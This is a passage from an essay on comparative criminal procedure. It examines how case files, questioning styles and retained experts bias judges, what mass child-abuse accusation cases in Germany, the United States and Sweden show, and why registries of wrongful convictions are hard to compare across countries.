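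The evidence still supports the narrower claim that, in close cases, deciders who expect guilt are less influenced by that expectation when two people, rather than one, sum up the established facts. Any court can easily arrange this, and continental courts already do when they hear closing speeches.

Damaska then designed an experiment to answer his question. Researchers would film a staged crime, such as a fatal accident caused by a drunken driver, and list every fact that a viewer could observe. Witnesses would watch the film and testify about it, perhaps joined by one planted liar. Some judges, helped by short summaries of the testimony, would let each witness talk and then ask questions. Others would listen to lawyers who had prepared their own witnesses and cross-examined the other side's. Half the judges in each group would first see film clips designed to make them expect guilt. Each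 judge would hand in a list of findings instead of a verdict, and the researchers would check the list against the film.

Even a clear result from such a test would not have ended the argument for him. He suspected that courts in the two traditions look for somewhat different things. Continental judges apply written rules that make a few precise facts relevant, and an official inquiry may suit that task. English and American judges work from earlier cases, where almost any detail may matter and the same events can look different from each side, so a contest may suit their work. This is speculative, and it matters less in a case like the bakery fire, where the dispute is simply whether the baker was there.

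### What reading the file does to a judge

German researchers tested file reading more directly in mock trials, which the criminal lawyer Bernd Schünemann reported in 1983. Judges who had read the file beforehand convicted more often than judges who had not. In *Perseverance in Courtroom Decisions*, Schünemann and Bandilla (1989) discussed this work along with other German and American simulations, some of which examined what happens to an incriminating statement after cross-examination has shown it to be wrong or useless. They concluded that information gets the most neutral treatment when the judge runs the trial actively but has no prior knowledge of the case, an arrangement that neither Germany nor the United States uses.

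A higher conviction rate among those who read the file does not necessarily mean they made more mistakes. They may have known of sound evidence that carried less weight in the hearing, or followed the testimony better. Some of the older German experiments also had samples that researchers would now consider too small. There are other reasons, however, to think that a file biases its reader.

One problem is that the judge meets the same evidence twice, first in writing and then in court. Suppose the neighbour's statement about the van is three times as likely if the baker is guilty as if he is innocent. A judge who initially thought guilt and innocence equally likely should put the chance of guilt at 75% after reading it. When the neighbour repeats the statement in court, she adds very little evidence, because a mistaken witness would repeat it just as readily as an accurate one. A judge who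 counts the written and spoken statements separately will raise the odds of guilt from three to one to nine to one, and put the chance of guilt at 90%.

A one-sided file can make its reader overconfident. In *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996) gave some people the arguments for only one side of a legal dispute and gave others, whom they called jurors, the arguments for both. They then asked for predictions of how many jurors would favour the plaintiff. People who had seen one side made predictions that leaned towards it, and were more confident but generally less accurate than people who had seen both. Those who had seen one side did not allow enough for the missing arguments, even when it was obvious that some were missing. A French case file may mislead its reader more, since it is supposed to cover both sides and can look complete when it isn't.

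Files also contain details that prove nothing about the crime. The Dutch psychologist Rassin calls the unintended influence of such details on the verdict a "context effect" and distinguishes it from confirmation bias. In experiments, knowing that a suspect had psychopathic traits made the fingerprint evidence seem stronger, although character has no bearing on whether two prints match. Rassin had earlier found that the same item of evidence looked stronger when it followed another that pointed the same way. Investigators who build a file around their theory arrange the evidence in this way.

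How much this matters among professionals is less certain. In a more recent German experiment, 143 judges and prosecutors read about a badly injured victim whose father was the suspect. A first witness supported the suspicion. A second had heard the attacker's voice and, depending on the version, either recognised it as the father's or said it sounded much too young to be his. This witness had heard the voice under the same conditions in both versions, but the professionals rated those conditions as worse when the testimony contradicted the suspicion. Their ratings of the witness's honesty and the statement's reliability hardly changed, and the overall effect was small.

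A follow-up with 519 students, 227 of them studying law, found the same pattern. On a nine-point scale, students rated the witnessing conditions at 5.62 when the statement fitted the suspicion and at 4.87 when it did not. Legal training made no visible difference. A difference of three-quarters of a point will rarely decide a case by itself, but in a real inquiry police officers, prosecutors and judges can each slightly discount the same inconvenient witness. The participants also had no stake in the father's guilt.

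People who have invested in a conclusion can tolerate much larger contradictions. In 2005 a German court convicted two people of killing a farmer, Rudolf Rupp, cutting up his body and feeding it to animals. In 2009 his car and his body turned up in the Danube. A court at first refused a retrial, reasoning that even if he had died in some other way, the remaining findings, such as the plan to kill him, were unaffected.

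### First impressions and last words

Experiments on the order of evidence often find that the side that speaks last has the advantage, although the power of early information would suggest that the first side should. Maegherman and colleagues reported in 2022 that guilt seemed more likely when the incriminating evidence came last than when the exculpatory evidence did. The students in the tavern experiment also gave more weight to the side that spoke last.

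Engel, Glöckner and Timme, in *Defendant Should Have the Last Word*, explain why either the first or the last evidence can have more influence. People resolve conflicting evidence by making it cohere. They may interpret later items to fit an early impression, or the last item may settle how they see all the others. The recommendation in the paper's title is based on two experiments, with 221 and 332 participants. Lind's review found that speaking last is an advantage when the decider is thinking about general issues, but not when someone's personal characteristics become important to the verdict.

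These results may be compatible with the German ones. In most order experiments, people passively take in a short case at one sitting, and the latest evidence is fresh in their minds. A presiding judge reads the file well before the trial, plans questions from it and then hears the answers. By the time the defence makes its final speech, he has had far longer to become attached to a theory than any participant in an experiment. Giving the defence the last word is easy and probably helps a little, but it is not a sufficient safeguard when the judge has spent a week with the prosecution's version.

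### A judge who has already made a decision

A 2019 study of Swedish judges by Moa Lidén and colleagues examined whether ordering a suspect's detention affects a judge differently from only reading about it. Judges who had themselves decided to detain the defendant were almost three times as likely to convict as those who learned that another judge had done so, according to Legal Cheek's *How to hack a judge's brain with science*.

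Both groups knew that the defendant was in custody, so that knowledge can't explain the extra convictions. Commitment is the obvious explanation, since judges who acquitted a defendant they had detained would be admitting that they had locked up someone who should have been free. Part of the gap may instead arise because judges who chose detention had presumably found the suspicion strong, while those who were told of a colleague's order included some who would have refused it. In other work by Lidén and colleagues, an earlier detention decision did not change how legal professionals rated a new and ambiguous piece of evidence, so commitment may affect some judgments more than others.

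In France, neither the judge who decided on detention nor the investigating judge may sit at the trial. In Germany, the trial court first decides whether the evidence is strong enough to open a trial, and the same professional judges usually then hear the case. They therefore have to find a conviction likely before they hear any witnesses. If the Swedish result is even roughly right, giving that preliminary decision to someone else would be worth the modest extra work of a second reading of the file.

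### Letting the witness talk

A witness in a continental court first gives his own account, and the judge interrupts only to help him express something, clear up a point or bring him back from complete irrelevance. In Germany, refusing a witness the chance to give this narrative can be a ground for overturning the verdict. The judge then asks questions, in a style that some English and American observers find conversational. A few of these questions test the witness's credibility, but the rules strictly forbid leading questions, which suggest their own answer.

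Damaska stressed that every kind of questioning distorts memory to some extent, but he expected less distortion from a questioner who doesn't need a particular answer. A witness who talks freely can also mention something that neither side would have asked about. The neighbour might remark that the officer had been very interested in the baker's van, and an attentive judge could then ask more about it.

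More probably, she will say she saw the baker's van. She believes it, and an open invitation to tell her story gives her no reason to doubt it. Free narrative works well for collecting what a witness remembers, but it does little to reveal that the memory is false. The decider also hears the account already in story order, which makes a coherent falsehood easier to accept. Continental judges may bring contradicting witnesses face to face. This method can fail badly when one suspect faces several accusers together, as happened in the Outreau affair, because the accusers hear one another's accounts and can support them.

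Cross-examination subjects witnesses to hostile questioning, which free narrative does not. The American evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore called it "the greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth". The baker's barrister has every reason to look for the moment when a pale van became the baker's van, and he can press the point with leading questions. Damaska thought that a hostile questioner might be better at exposing poor observation and faulty memory, but he considered this advantage much less certain than that of a passive decider, who suspends judgment for longer.

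The same technique can make a witness who is right look unreliable, even when the lawyer does nothing improper. Frankel, a trial judge, described it as "equally lethal for heroes and villains". Preparation makes this easier, because a witness who has rehearsed with one lawyer answers him fluently and then hesitates a few minutes later when the other lawyer asks questions. The decider may mistake the witness's surprise for dishonesty.

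Observers spent three months coding exchanges between lawyers and witnesses in ordinary cases in the courts of Townsville, Queensland. During cross-examination, lawyers asked for less information and witnesses gave less. The exchanges were also less friendly, and lawyers had more power in them. Such tension can impair recall. Cross-examination evidently isn't a good way to gather information, but this is a limited criticism because lawyers mostly use it to attack testimony the court has already heard. A procedure can let witnesses give an open account first and face hostile questions afterwards.

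### Whose witness it is

Continental courts treat every witness as the court's own. Contacting one to shape his testimony can come close to a criminal offence, whereas an American lawyer who did not prepare his witnesses would be neglecting his work. *Adversary Pretrial Procedures and Testimonial Evidence* (Sheppard and Vidmar, 1980) gives details of the filmed-fight experiment that show when a lawyer's interview slants testimony.

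Psychology students played both lawyers and witnesses. The researchers ran the experiment twice, with 52 witnesses and then with 51, and gave each witness a different lawyer. The witnesses testified a week after seeing the film of the fight. The results depended heavily on the lawyer's personality. Lawyers who scored low on a measure of Machiavellianism, roughly a willingness to manipulate people, often ended up with testimony that hurt their own clients. The people who had to decide the case had not seen the film, and the biased testimony affected both their impression of the facts and their view of who was responsible.

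Sheppard and Vidmar thought that trained lawyers would influence witnesses more than students had, which would make their estimate conservative. They also acknowledged that real trials may have safeguards that the experiment lacked. Cross-examination is one, but it works poorly against this distortion because a witness who has unconsciously filled a gap in memory to suit a lawyer's theory is not hiding anything.

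Forbidding lawyers to interview witnesses would not remove the problem entirely. Neil Vidmar and Nancy Laird later found that witnesses leaned towards the side that had called them even when no lawyer had coached them. People apparently treat the summons itself as a request for help. If so, an English or American court could reduce the slant by calling important witnesses itself, and lawyers could still cross-examine them.

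Professional training gives experts only limited protection against bias toward the side that hires them. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, researchers paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same offenders from the same files, and misled them about who was employing them. Those who believed they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who believed they were working for the defence, although all of them used well-researched scoring instruments. A court that appoints its own fire expert avoids this source of bias, but it then has only one expert. If that expert heard the police theory before visiting the bakery, the baker needs someone who can point this out.

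### Deciding what to withhold, and from whom

The simplest reform is to bar anyone who investigated the case, ordered detention or approved the charge from deciding it. The objections are mostly practical, since a second judge has to learn the case and small courts may not have one. But the new judge can still pick up the investigator's theory from the case file. Even a trial judge who has never met the suspects may start from a file compiled by someone convinced of their guilt.

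A stricter rule also withholds the file from the judge. Experiments give little support to the simpler alternative of letting judges read everything and telling them to disregard the unreliable parts. Engel, Golder and Rahal gave 1,432 Americans short criminal cases, some of which included inadmissible evidence. Information from an unauthorised wiretap strongly affected their verdicts, and the researchers' attempts to correct for it reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. A defendant's criminal record never made a guilty verdict significantly more likely. Perhaps a court can withhold only part of the file, starting with the material that looks most like proof.

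If the judge is not given the case file, he or she cannot ask informed questions, so the lawyers must ask them. Italy accepted this in 1989. The change is safe only if defence lawyers can do the job, which is a large assumption given the low investigation rates among New York's appointed lawyers. When the defence lawyer is bad and the judge is uninformed, there may be nobody in court who knows what to ask a witness.

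Some continental reformers preferred to shorten the file. According to Damaska, they wanted the judge to know enough to question witnesses but too little to reach a final opinion. For the neighbour, one line might be enough, such as "she lives opposite and will speak about vehicles she saw that night". But if whoever writes that line puts "she will identify the baker's van" instead, it does most of the harm that a full file would.

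Schünemann and Bandilla recommended an active judge who has not read the file, which seems to conflict with the rule that nobody can question well without knowing the case. Free narrative partly solves this problem, because a judge needs no preparation to say "tell me what you saw". The judge can then follow up on the answer, and lawyers who have read the file can cover what the judge missed. The first witnesses would get the least informed questions, so the court would sometimes have to recall them. Trials would take longer, and a judge could still become attached to a theory by the second day.

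A court with several members could divide the work instead. One judge would read the file and question the witnesses, and the others would decide without having read it. French assize courts partly follow this model, but the presiding judge votes with the jurors and can tell them what the file contains. Excluding the presiding judge from the deliberations and the vote would stop the file from influencing the verdict in this way, but it would require an additional judge. The others would still get a fair idea of what the presiding judge thinks from the questions.

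Giving the file to whoever decides the case does not work well in an otherwise adversarial trial. Damaska explained why English and American lawyers object so strongly to a judge or juror with independent knowledge. Such a person will tend to side with whichever party's account matches what he already knows, and the parties will put less effort into the contest once they see that it no longer decides the result. The court then loses the thorough argument that was supposed to correct the judge's preconceptions.

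Any of these changes can also fail because the people who must carry it out were trained for something else. Germany's code of 1877 allowed the parties to cross-examine witnesses, but a century later nobody used the provision, though it was still in the code. In the 1960s a Croatian court let the parties question witnesses in place of the judge, because its chief justice had admired cross-examination on a visit to America. The trial run was badly prepared, and Damaska, who knew of it at first hand, called it a fiasco. Most of Latin America has since moved from inquisitorial to adversarial trials, which Cavise, in *The Transition from the Inquisitorial to the Accusatorial System of Trial Procedure*, counts among the more dramatic legal developments of a generation. Some of the region's own lawyers have hesitated about the change. Judges who have always questioned from the file need practice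 to question without it, and lawyers who have only ever added a few questions at the end have to learn to cross-examine.

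## Mass abuse accusations under different procedures

In the 1980s and 1990s, several countries had affairs in which a few children's statements grew into a story of mass abuse. The table lists five such affairs, which courts handled under different procedures. It also includes a Swedish case in which Thomas Quick, a psychiatric patient, confessed to murders and his lawyer did not dispute the confessions.

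| Case | Trials | Result at trial | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Münster, Germany | 1992–1995 | Acquittal of the one defendant | Unchanged |
| Worms, Germany | 1994–1997 | No convictions among 25 accused | Unchanged |
| McMartin, California | 1987–1990 | No convictions | Prosecutors dropped the remaining charges |
| Kern County, California | Mostly mid-1980s | At least 36 people convicted | Courts overturned 34 convictions |
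| Wenatchee, Washington | Mid-1990s | Many guilty pleas, some convictions by juries, some acquittals | Release of everyone in prison |
| Thomas Quick, Sweden | 1994–2001 | Convictions for eight murders | Cleared of all eight by 2013 |

All six became famous, so they are a poor sample. Journalists don't cover false accusations that the police drop after a week, or false convictions that nobody has discovered.

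### Münster and Worms

The Münster defendant had worked at a Montessori nursery. The website Little Rascals Day Care Case (2012) quotes the sociologist Hans Sebald, who wrote that the children also accused people with no connection to the nursery, such as taxi drivers, and talked about coffins, trap doors and secret underground vaults. The alarm then spread to other schools. A psychologist's report described the parents and children as a "group mind" who kept reinforcing one another's suggestions. In August 1994, almost two years after the trial began, the newspaper taz reported that the outcome seemed open again and that the defendant was free. The court acquitted him the following May, and taz reported an uproar after the verdict.

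The Worms affair began with an accusation in a divorce case, according to UBSKM's *Expertise Glaubhaftigkeitsbegutachtung*, a report from Germany's federal commissioner on child sexual abuse. The accusation concerned two children who were living with their grandmother. The youth welfare office sent her to Wildwasser, a child-protection association, where a staff member questioned the children using fairy tales, interviews that resembled interrogations, and leading questions. These techniques came from Tilman Fürniss, a professor of psychiatry in Münster, and were meant to help children disclose abuse. The staff member became convinced that she had found abuse on a huge scale. Wildwasser sent the children to a paediatrician, who agreed without considering natural causes for their injuries. Police arrested 25 people on suspicion of abusing 16 children.

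The prosecutors had a duty to look for evidence that could clear the accused, and police searches had found nothing to support the children's statements. A court then had to find convictions likely before it could open the trials. None of these checks stopped the case, and some of the accused spent up to 21 months in detention, where one woman died.

The Worms trials themselves stopped the false story. Most of the judges had probably read the file and agreed to open the trials, which should have made them slow to change their minds, but they acquitted the defendants. The judge who presided over two of the trials concluded that the mass abuse had never happened.

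The judges in Worms had a lot of help from an expert and from the defence. Universität Dortmund's *Sexueller Missbrauch* (1997), a press release, describes a report by the university's psychologist Burkhard Schade as decisive for the acquittals of December 1996. Schade had found that repeated questioning had unintentionally changed what the children said. The same release calls courts "hopelessly overburdened" when they have to judge whether a child is telling the truth. The defendants in Worms also fought hard, and lawyers' fees helped to ruin some of their families. The acquittals are evidence that judge-led trials can reject a false story, but not that the judges would have done so without good experts and an expensive defence.

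The verdicts came too late to undo much of the damage. Six children never went back to their parents, and the youth office in Worms did not accept the court's conclusion. Doctors had also found strong signs that one girl really had been abused, and the second judgment dated that abuse to her time in care.

### Starting from the assumption that the statement is untrue

Two years later, Germany's Federal Court of Justice set minimum standards for the experts on whom these trials had relied. The judgment, BGH (1999), concerned a girl of 14 who said that her adoptive father had abused her for eight years. A psychologist working for the trial court had found her statement credible, and the court had sentenced him to six and a half years in prison. German judges normally assess witnesses themselves and ask for such a report only in exceptional cases. When they do, the expert must now proceed as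 follows:

1. The expert asks whether this particular statement comes from real experience. Whether the witness is generally an honest person is a separate matter, which the expert leaves aside.
2. The expert assumes that the statement is untrue. The court called this assumption the null hypothesis.
3. The expert lists the ways in which an untrue statement could have arisen in this case, such as a deliberate lie, the witness's own imagination or suggestion by an adult. The list needs to include only explanations that look realistic, given what the investigation has found.
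4. For each explanation, the expert chooses methods that could help to test it.
5. If the facts no longer fit the assumption that the statement is untrue, the expert drops it and treats the statement as true. If a realistic explanation for an untrue statement remains, the assumption stands.

The expert tests for a lie mainly by studying the content of the statement. It is hard to invent a complicated event and stick to it for months, so liars tend to leave out odd details, unexpected complications and actions that somebody began but did not finish. They also want to seem believable, so they rarely correct themselves or admit forgetting something. Each of these features alone identifies true statements only slightly better than chance. The court accepted that they are much more informative together, but it did not allow experts to count them and apply a pass mark. The expert also compares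 what the witness has said on different occasions, and considers whether someone of the witness's age and knowledge could have made the story up.

None of these features helps to distinguish a true statement from a suggested one. A child who has absorbed an adult's expectations sincerely believes the account and isn't trying to impress anyone, so the account can be as detailed and natural as a real memory. The expert therefore has to find out how the statement arose, including whom the child first told and how the statement changed afterwards. In the bakery case, this would mean going back to the neighbour's police interview.

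The psychologist in the 1999 case had considered lying and suggestion, but not whether the girl might have filled gaps in her memory. If she had, she might have accused her adoptive father of more than he had done, even if he had really assaulted her. Some of the alleged acts were years old, and the girl had already described them to her grandmother, some Jehovah's Witnesses, the police and a judge. An expert who asks only whether a child is telling the truth can easily miss such a mixture of real and false accusations, which also occurred in Outreau.

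The defence identified specific flaws in the report and asked for a second expert, relying on a written opinion from the head of the Dortmund unit that Schade had led during the Worms trials. The trial court refused because it considered its own expert careful and experienced. The Federal Court then consulted two other experts, who agreed that the report was inadequate, and it sent the case back for a new trial. Under the judgment, a court that refuses a second expert must normally respond in detail to specific criticisms of the first expert's report. This adds a limited adversarial element to an official inquiry and gives the defence a reason to look for what the official expert has missed.

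### Objections to the German standard

UBSKM objects to the term "null hypothesis", which comes from statistics. A researcher testing a drug can calculate how probable the observed difference between two groups would be if the drug had no effect. An expert assessing one child's statement has no comparable figure, so the term makes a careful judgment sound like a measurement. The term also encourages a yes-or-no answer. If the expert cannot rule out suggestion, the method gives no way to express how probable the accusation is, even though it may be very probable.

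The evidence for the method is also thin. UBSKM cite a finding that only seven of the 19 features experts now use have more or less adequate support. They also cite a review of 51 English-language publications, in which most participants were students and about half of the credibility experiments used invented case descriptions or similar material instead of a child's own statement. Only months earlier, the same panel of judges had rejected lie-detector tests as worthless evidence. Studies had put the tests' accuracy at about 70% to 90%, but the judges objected that most of the studies were simulations. UBSKM find it hard to see why the panel demanded so much less of statement analysis.

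The most serious objection is that true accusations can go unsupported. Suppose that 100 children accuse somebody and 90 of them are right. If poor interviewing makes it impossible to rule out suggestion in half of the cases, experts will be unable to support about 45 true accusations, along with about five false ones. In those cases the expert concludes only that the statement might be untrue, but a court can easily read this as a finding that the child was not abused. UBSKM say that lower courts have gone further and turned a method for experts into a rule for judges. Civil and social courts have adopted it too, with little reflection.

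A criminal court has a better reason to accept this drawback, because it must acquit if it has a reasonable doubt. But that rule applies after the court has weighed all the evidence, and it does not require the court to doubt each witness separately. LG Kempten's *Abweichung des Tatgerichts von einem aussagepsychologischen Gutachten* (2025) confirms that a trial judge may also depart from the expert's report after independently finding that some of the underlying facts are different. The case concerned a child who was five at the time of the alleged offence. UBSKM criticises the experts' method but concedes that nobody currently has a better one.

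The Münster and Worms acquittals came before the standard, so it cannot explain them, although some of the same psychologists were involved in both. The standard also has not kept doubtful cases out of court. In 2004 a court in Saarbrücken began trying a group of people for the rape and murder of Pascal Zimmer, a five-year-old who had disappeared three years earlier. The court acquitted twelve defendants in 2007.

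### Three American cases

The McMartin case began in 1983, when a mother accused a teacher at a preschool near Los Angeles of molesting her son. Interviewers then questioned hundreds of current and former pupils in highly suggestive ways, and the allegations grew to include satanic rituals in underground tunnels. Prosecutors charged seven people. After a preliminary hearing that lasted about a year and a half, a judge sent all seven to trial. A week later, the district attorney dropped the charges against everyone except Peggy McMartin Buckey and her son Ray. A jury acquitted her on all counts and him on most, but could not agree on the rest. A second jury also failed to agree, and the prosecution gave up in 1990, after Ray had spent about five years in jail.

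The adversarial contest helped here. The interviewers had filmed their sessions with the children, so the defence could show the jury how the accusations had come about. Some jurors said afterwards that the interviewers had led the children. But this was the longest criminal case the United States had seen, and the defence took years of work that few defendants could pay for.

Kern County's prosecutions took place in the same state, under the same law and in the same decade. In 1982 two sisters accused their parents, Alvin and Debbie McCuan, after their step-grandmother coached them. The accusations grew to include an alleged sex ring involving another couple, Scott and Brenda Kniffen, whose two sons also made accusations. Nobody found physical evidence. A jury convicted all four adults in 1984, and the Kniffens stayed in prison until 1996. Similar accusations spread through the county, and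 as many as 60 children eventually testified about abuse.

John Stoll, another defendant in the county, spent about nineteen years in prison. A court released him in 2004, after several of the men who had accused him as boys said investigators had pressed them into it. The investigators had not recorded the interviews, so his lawyer could cross-examine the boys but could not show the jury what adults had said to them earlier.

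In Wenatchee, a small city in Washington State, detective Robert Perez investigated accusations that came largely from his foster daughter. In March 1995 he drove her around the area with two social workers so she could point out places where she said abuse had happened. Police arrested more than forty adults. Many of the suspects were poor or had intellectual disabilities, and they pleaded guilty. Juries acquitted suspects who had hired private lawyers.

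This difference is useful evidence because the detective, the town and the kind of accusation were the same for both groups. It suggests that a determined defence could defeat the story and that a guilty plea prevented anyone from trying. But the groups differed in other ways. People who could afford a lawyer were probably better able to resist pressure from a detective, so the prosecution may have had fewer confessions to use against them.

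### A confession that the defence did not dispute

Thomas Quick, whose real name is Sture Bergwall, was a patient in a secure psychiatric clinic at Säter, in central Sweden. In the early 1990s he began to confess to murders during therapy. His therapists believed that patients could recover repressed memories of terrible events, and the clinic was giving him large doses of sedatives. He eventually confessed to about thirty killings, but no forensic evidence tied him to any of them.

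Swedish trials are mainly adversarial. A prosecutor leads the investigation and must consider evidence on both sides, and the parties then present their cases to a court of professional and lay judges. Sweden has no American-style guilty plea, so the prosecution still had to prove the murders in court. Six trials between 1994 and 2001 each ended in a conviction.

Quick wanted the court to convict him and his lawyer did not argue otherwise, so the prosecution, the defence and the defendant all supported the same story. The judges heard that Quick knew things that only the killer could know, but not how he had learned them. The journalist Hannes Råstam later read the full records of the police interviews. In them, Quick at first described Therese Johannesen, a dark-haired girl of nine who had disappeared in Norway, as blonde. His account became more accurate over many interviews, as the investigators'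 questions and reactions gave him clues. In the same case, experts had identified fragments from a forest as burnt human bone, but later tests found that they contained wood fibre and glue.

The normal reviews did not correct the error. In 2006 Sweden's Chancellor of Justice, who supervises public authorities, considered a complaint about the investigations and found no reason to act. Quick told Råstam in 2008 that he had invented everything. He then applied for retrials with a new lawyer, who did contest the evidence. Courts reopened all the cases, and prosecutors dropped the last charge in 2013.

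This case shows better than the other five what an adversarial trial loses when one side does not contest the evidence. Passive judges had little chance of finding the early interviews themselves. A judge who had read the whole investigation file might have noticed that the confessions kept changing, although a summary would have hidden this. But few defendants confess to everything, and a defence lawyer who ignores such a client's wishes faces an ethical difficulty. The case is weak evidence of how Swedish courts treat defendants who insist that they are innocent.

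### The form of trial and the first interview

The form of trial does not explain the pattern in these cases. California's adversarial courts convicted nobody in the McMartin case but dozens of people in Kern County. German judges acquitted the defendants in Münster and Worms, but in the 1999 case a German court imprisoned a man based on an inadequate report, and another believed a false story in the case of the farmer Rudolf Rupp. The countries also differ in their sentences, their appeals and the help they give to poor defendants, and there are too few cases to separate the effects of these differences from the effect of the form of trial.

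The way adults questioned the children better explains how the stories began. *Suggestive interviewing in the McMartin Preschool and Kelly Michaels daycare abuse cases* (Schreiber, Bellah and colleagues, 2006) compared 54 interview transcripts from McMartin, from the case of Kelly Michaels, a New Jersey nursery worker who spent five years in prison before an appeal court reversed her conviction, and from ordinary cases at a child protection service. The interviewers in the McMartin and Michaels cases used more of the techniques that can produce a false statement. According to In-Mind's *Children are poor witnesses. Or are they?*, they brought in information that the child had not mentioned, rewarded the answers they expected, doubted the others, told children what other children had said, and invited them to speculate. In-Mind considers suggestive questioning the likely source of the children's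 statements in Münster and Worms as well.

These techniques were used in more than one country. Faller (2015) writes in *40 Years of FI of Children* that when professionals rediscovered child sexual abuse in the mid-1970s, they sought information "by any means necessary", including repeated interviews and leading questions. Concern about false allegations began to change this in the mid-1980s, partly because of the nursery cases. Faller adds that professionals still disagree about whether abuse occurred in some of those cases. An acquittal or successful appeal does not settle the question, so a few of the stories may have been only partly false.

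Bad interviewing explains the accusations but cannot fully explain the verdicts, because children were questioned badly in both Worms and Kern County, yet only the Kern County defendants went to prison. The verdicts may also have depended on whether the court could learn how the statements arose. The McMartin jurors saw films of the interviews, and the Worms judges had experts who studied how the children had been questioned. Stoll's jury had no recording, and Quick's judges never heard about most of his early mistakes. These cases suggest that this information mattered, but they were not chosen to test that idea.

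Better interviewing is possible under either procedure. *A Structured Interview protocol Improves the quality and informativeness of investigative interviews* (Lamb, Orbach and colleagues, 2007) reviews a method developed at the US National Institute of Child Health and Human Development, which gives interviewers a structured plan that relies on open invitations to talk. The review covers studies of its use in more than 40,000 interviews and reports a dramatic improvement in their quality. This measures how adults ask questions, not how many false convictions the method has prevented.

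Getting everyone to work this way is harder. Wood (2000), in *How Sexual Abuse Interviews Go Astray*, distinguishes improper interviewing, such as pressing a child to agree, from merely clumsy interviewing, which is more common and probably harder to eliminate. Germany's child psychiatrists opposed recommending the American protocol for general use because nobody had tested it in German-speaking countries. They preferred to train the people likely to hear a child's first account. In Worms, that person was a charity worker, who finished her interviews before any judge or defence lawyer was involved.

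## What the records of wrongful convictions can and cannot show

Registries of people convicted and later cleared look like better evidence than a few famous cases of whether inquisitorial or adversarial trials convict fewer innocent people. *Comparative perspectives on wrongful convictions* (Toglia, Helm and colleagues, 2026) reports 3,797 US cases since 1989, or about 11 per million inhabitants. *113 innocents wrongly convicted in Europe, totaling over 800 years in jail* (NL Times, 2023) reports 12 Dutch cases since 1970, with 14 people cleared, or less than one per million.

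A wrongful conviction enters a registry only after somebody has discovered it and an official body has agreed to undo it. Both steps are much easier in some countries than in others, so these figures can't be taken at face value as evidence that inquisitorial procedure is more than ten times safer.

### Errors made and errors found

The number of known exonerations is roughly a product:

known exonerations = innocent people convicted × chance of discovery × chance that the authorities reopen the case and clear the person

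Suppose that two countries each convict 100,000 people of serious crimes.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent people convicted | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Chance that someone discovers the error | 2% | 0.5% |
| Errors discovered | 20 | 15 |
| Chance that the authorities reopen the case and clear the person | 50% | 20% |
| Known exonerations | 10 | 3 |

Country A convicts a third as many innocent people as the other country but reports more than three times as many exonerations. Anyone who sees only the exonerations in the last row will wrongly conclude that Country A convicts more innocent people. Correcting this mistake requires both percentages, and nobody has reliable estimates of them for any country.

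American figures show that the number of exonerations in a year depends heavily on when wrongful convictions are discovered. The National Registry of Exonerations' *2024 Annual Report* (2025) records more than 250 exonerations for 2022 but 147 for 2024. By April 2026, the registry had found only 97 for 2025, according to *False or misleading forensic evidence remains a major factor* (Levy, 2026). People exonerated in 2024 had lost 13.5 years in prison on average, so most of the mistakes were old, and the decline does not mean that courts became more accurate over those three years. The peak in 2022 came largely from Chicago, where a police sergeant named Ronald Watts and his officers had planted drugs and weapons on people. Once this was discovered, the courts cleared his victims in large groups.

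Someone also has to do the work of overturning a wrongful conviction. Innocence organisations or units in prosecutors' offices that review old convictions took part in 93 of the 147 exonerations in 2024. The registry doesn't show how many of these would have happened without them. Germany had no established innocence project in 2014, according to Grunewald's *Comparing Injustices* (2014).

The type of crime also affects whether a wrongful conviction is discovered. *Wrongful Convictions with Prison Sentences in Spain* (Sánchez, Blanco-Velasco and colleagues, 2024) cites a study of 340 American exonerations between 1989 and 2003, 95% of them for rape or murder. These crimes account for about 2% of American convictions for serious crime. They often leave biological traces that a laboratory can test years later, and their long sentences give prisoners time and a reason to keep contesting the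 conviction. Someone wrongly convicted of theft has usually left prison before anyone would look at the case.

A wrongful conviction can remain uncorrected long after the error is discovered. Kerry Max Cook, whom Texas had twice sentenced to death for murder, accepted a plea deal in 1999 that let him go free. Two months later, DNA results tied the victim's former lover to the evidence. The state's highest criminal court did not declare Cook innocent until 2024, so the case was missing from the count of exonerations for 25 years.

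Ordinary appeals rarely helped the Americans whom DNA tests later cleared. Among the first 200, appeal courts had given some form of relief to 28 and upheld the convictions of the other 172, often calling the evidence of guilt "overwhelming". This sample probably makes appeals look worse than they are, because a prisoner who wins outright on appeal never needs a DNA test and so isn't included. But the cases show that a reviewing court can be very confident that an innocent person is guilty.

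### What each list counts

*European exonerations* (Schneider, Geven and Schell-Leugers, 2026) describes the European Registry of Exonerations (EUREX), which does not cover the United Kingdom. A separate registry at the University of Exeter lists UK convictions that courts quashed because of problems with the evidence or its interpretation, according to The Justice Gap's *Four out of 10 miscarriages of justice involve unreliable witnesses*. Other researchers have looked for cases in a single country. Sánchez and colleagues read review judgments of the Spanish Supreme Court, while Lupária and Greco, in *Unveiling Wrongful Convictions Between the U.S. and Italy*, relied on compensation payments.

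| Area | Period | Count | What puts a case on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Since 1989 | 3,797 | Official clearance after new evidence of innocence |
| United Kingdom | Since 1970 | 507 | A quashed conviction, because of problems with the evidence |
| Europe without the United Kingdom | Since 1970 | 144 | Clearance in reopened proceedings after a final conviction |
| Spain | 1996–2022 | 88 | A Supreme Court review that overturned a sentence of detention |
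| Italy | 1991–2018 | 153 | State compensation for a wrongful conviction |

The Italian payments alone outnumber all the cases in EUREX, mainly because of how researchers found the cases. European court files are mostly closed to the public, so EUREX depends on newspapers, documentaries, podcasts, published judgments and tips from lawyers. Most of its cases are homicides, which journalists write about. The Spanish researchers went through a court's judgments instead and found mostly minor crimes.

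A country can also have no entries because nobody has looked. EUREX listed no Belgian cases in November 2025, and some Belgian lawyers and journalists say their country has no wrongful convictions. De Beuf and Otgaar (2026), in *Convicting the Innocent in Belgium*, searched the official gazette and old newspapers and found 28 cases from 1830 to 1963. All of them are too old for EUREX, but Belgian courts are unlikely to have stopped making such mistakes in 1963.

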